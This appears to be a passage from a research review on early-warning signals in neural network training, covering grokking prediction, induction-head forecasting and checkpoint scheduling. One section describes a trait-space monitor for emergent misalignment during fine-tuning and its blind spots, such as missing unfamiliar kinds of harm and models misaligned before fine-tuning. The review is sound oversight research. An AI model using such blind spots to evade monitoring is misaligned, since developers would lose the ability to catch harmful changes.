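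*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a formula for predicting when grokking will happen, which had an average error of 15.1% on runs not used to fit it. The result depends on the definition of grokking. When the threshold was 95% test accuracy, the grokking times for 29 seeds formed a single cluster. At 99%, nine seeds formed a second group with times as late as step 46,880, because their accuracy kept oscillating after the initial jump.

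*ILDR* (2026) uses a measure that is high when the network's internal vectors form compact, well-separated groups, one for each answer. In one experiment, this measure gave a signal 1,300 steps before grokking, while the signal from the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, came 400 steps after it. But the measure's standard deviation before grokking was larger than its mean, so false alarms could be common.

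Karlov and Kravatskiy's dimension estimate also gave a weak signal of grokking when they applied it to the weight norm. The estimate was higher while test accuracy was rising than before and after in only two of six comparable runs. A brief dip in the estimate separated the runs that grokked from the controls under 24 of the method's 26 settings. The dip no longer separated them under any setting after the researchers removed the linear trend from the weight norm, so it may have reflected a steady drift in the weights.

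### Forecasting induction heads

Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective, because researchers choose their measures after the change has happened. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead fixed a rule in advance and tested it on new runs.

The rule relies on the order in which an induction circuit forms. When a previous-token head, the first half of the circuit, reaches a set strength, the rule raises an alarm and predicts that the model will learn to copy repeated sequences 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe derived this interval from 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the forecast narrowed a 1,750-step range to 300 steps.

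A rule based on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median warning time was only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the previous-token head. The change was already under way by the time it was visible in the loss.

In the first two tests on new runs, the forecast interval was correct for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not develop induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule produced no false alarms in these models.

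Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop induction heads. It stopped giving these false alarms when it also required an early gain in copying at the same time as the internal signal. An internal component that is a good warning in one setting can therefore be misleading in another, where the network uses it for something else.

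The fixed interval also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, which would have put the event far outside the predicted range. Howe replaced the interval with a ratio,

$$t_{\text{event}}\approx1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}},$$

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict copying between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This version was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate.

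These are the strongest prospective results for an internal warning, but they concern one well-understood ability in very small models. Howe had less success with grokking. On arithmetic tasks, no rule kept false alarms below 5%, because some networks developed the right internal structure and still failed to generalize. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mainly detected Howe's changes to the training procedure.

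### Detecting harmful changes

An accurate detector of internal change would still need to separate harmful changes from ordinary learning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for this purpose. They found seven directions in a model's internal vectors that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the average internal vector $\bar h$ had moved along each direction $d$ since the start of fine-tuning:

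$$\Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{now}}-\bar h_{\text{start}})\cdot d .$$

A statistical model then used the seven values to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

In a test on 36 new fine-tuning runs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 2.0% of the safe ones. A similar detector that used only the training loss missed 47.0% and raised false alarms at 15.9%.

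The size of an internal change was a poor guide to its danger. The team trained four models on matched sets of safe and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In the Llama model, training on the safe advice moved the internal vectors 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice did. Yet across all four models, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after training on the safe advice, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the dangerous advice.

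The monitor detects emergent misalignment but rarely predicts it. In 16 of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the measured misalignment. It came earlier in four runs and later in four. The monitor's main benefit is that it saves time, since developers can use it to decide when to run slower tests of the model's behaviour.

The monitor also depends on examples of the harm it is supposed to find, so it could easily miss a new kind of harmful change. When the team removed the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data from the examples used to build it, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning.

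### How many alarms would be worth investigating?

Suppose a developer used the roughness rule on a run of 450,000 steps, the length of pre-training for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. At the rate measured by Karlov and Kravatskiy, the number of false alarms would be

$$450{,}000\times\frac{2.44}{10{,}000}\approx110 .$$

The kept history of that run contains 154 spikes. If the rule predicted all of them, with one alarm each, the developer would receive 264 alarms. Let $p$ be the share of true spikes that mark an important internal change. The share of alarms worth investigating is then

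$$\frac{154\,p}{154+110}.$$

| Assumed share of spikes that mark an important change | Useful alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 7.7 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 15.4 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 77 | 29% |

The calculation depends on several untested assumptions. It applies a false-alarm rate from tiny networks to a very large one, leaves out spikes on discarded branches, and assumes that false alarms never coincide with an important change. Nobody has measured $p$, so the percentages in the first column are only illustrations.

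The result depends much more on $p$ than on the quality of the warning rule. Even with no false alarms, a share of 1% would leave the developer with 154 alarms and only one or two important changes. Some of those changes could coincide with spikes by chance, because networks also change between spikes. Alarms help to find important changes only if such changes are more common near spikes than at other times.

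### Triggered or scheduled checks

The best argument for using spikes to choose checkpoints is that it takes almost no extra work, because developers already record the loss and save checkpoints. The two *PolyPythias* runs with visible spikes also had lasting problems. When developers delete old checkpoints to save storage, as the *K2-Horizon* team did, they could also use an alarm to choose which ones to keep.

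However, keeping and testing the extra checkpoints takes a lot of storage and computing power. The largest model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, so saving one copy before and one after each of 264 alarms would require about 400 terabytes, compared with 68 terabytes for a copy every 5,000 steps.

A developer who watched only for spikes would also miss many important changes. During grokking, a new circuit grows while the training loss is flat, and researchers have used POLCA and the local learning coefficient to find other changes beneath smooth loss curves. Better training methods can also remove spikes that might have served as a warning. Networks trained with corrected cross-entropy had no slingshots and still learned to generalize. In the last stage of mid-training, the largest *K2-Horizon* model had no spikes while its loss fell from 0.45 to 0.41, so a developer relying on spikes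 would have had no reason to examine it during that stage.

Checks at fixed intervals do not have this weakness. Checking every 5,000 steps would require 90 evaluations over the whole run and could detect, within 5,000 steps, any lasting change that the tests can measure. A developer who could run 264 evaluations could space them evenly, about 1,700 steps apart. Checks triggered by an event are more useful when a change soon disappears or when its exact timing matters.

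Karlov and Kravatskiy compared the two approaches in a different kind of network, one that compressed sentences into a short code and then reconstructed them. They repeatedly raised and lowered a penalty on the code, which made the network lose and regain information about the sentences. They counted a change as found if a check confirmed it within 512 steps. The table shows how many of the 41 changes each approach found.

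| Extra checks allowed per run | Fixed intervals | Triggered by the dimension estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 12 | 38 | 28 |
| 24 | 40 | 36 |

Triggered checks were better only with the smallest budget. This part of each run lasted 6,144 steps, so 12 evenly spaced checks are 512 steps apart, which is exactly the permitted delay. When checks are that frequent, a trigger can add little. The triggered method did not always use all 12 checks, but fixed intervals still found 34 changes with the same number of checks.

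A developer could combine the approaches by taking a low-compute internal measurement at every scheduled checkpoint and running full behavioural tests when the result is unusual. Nghiem and colleagues propose using their monitor similarly. The developer would also need to decide in advance which results require a response, such as changing the data or rolling back the run, and then check that the response worked. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system has done all of this at scale.
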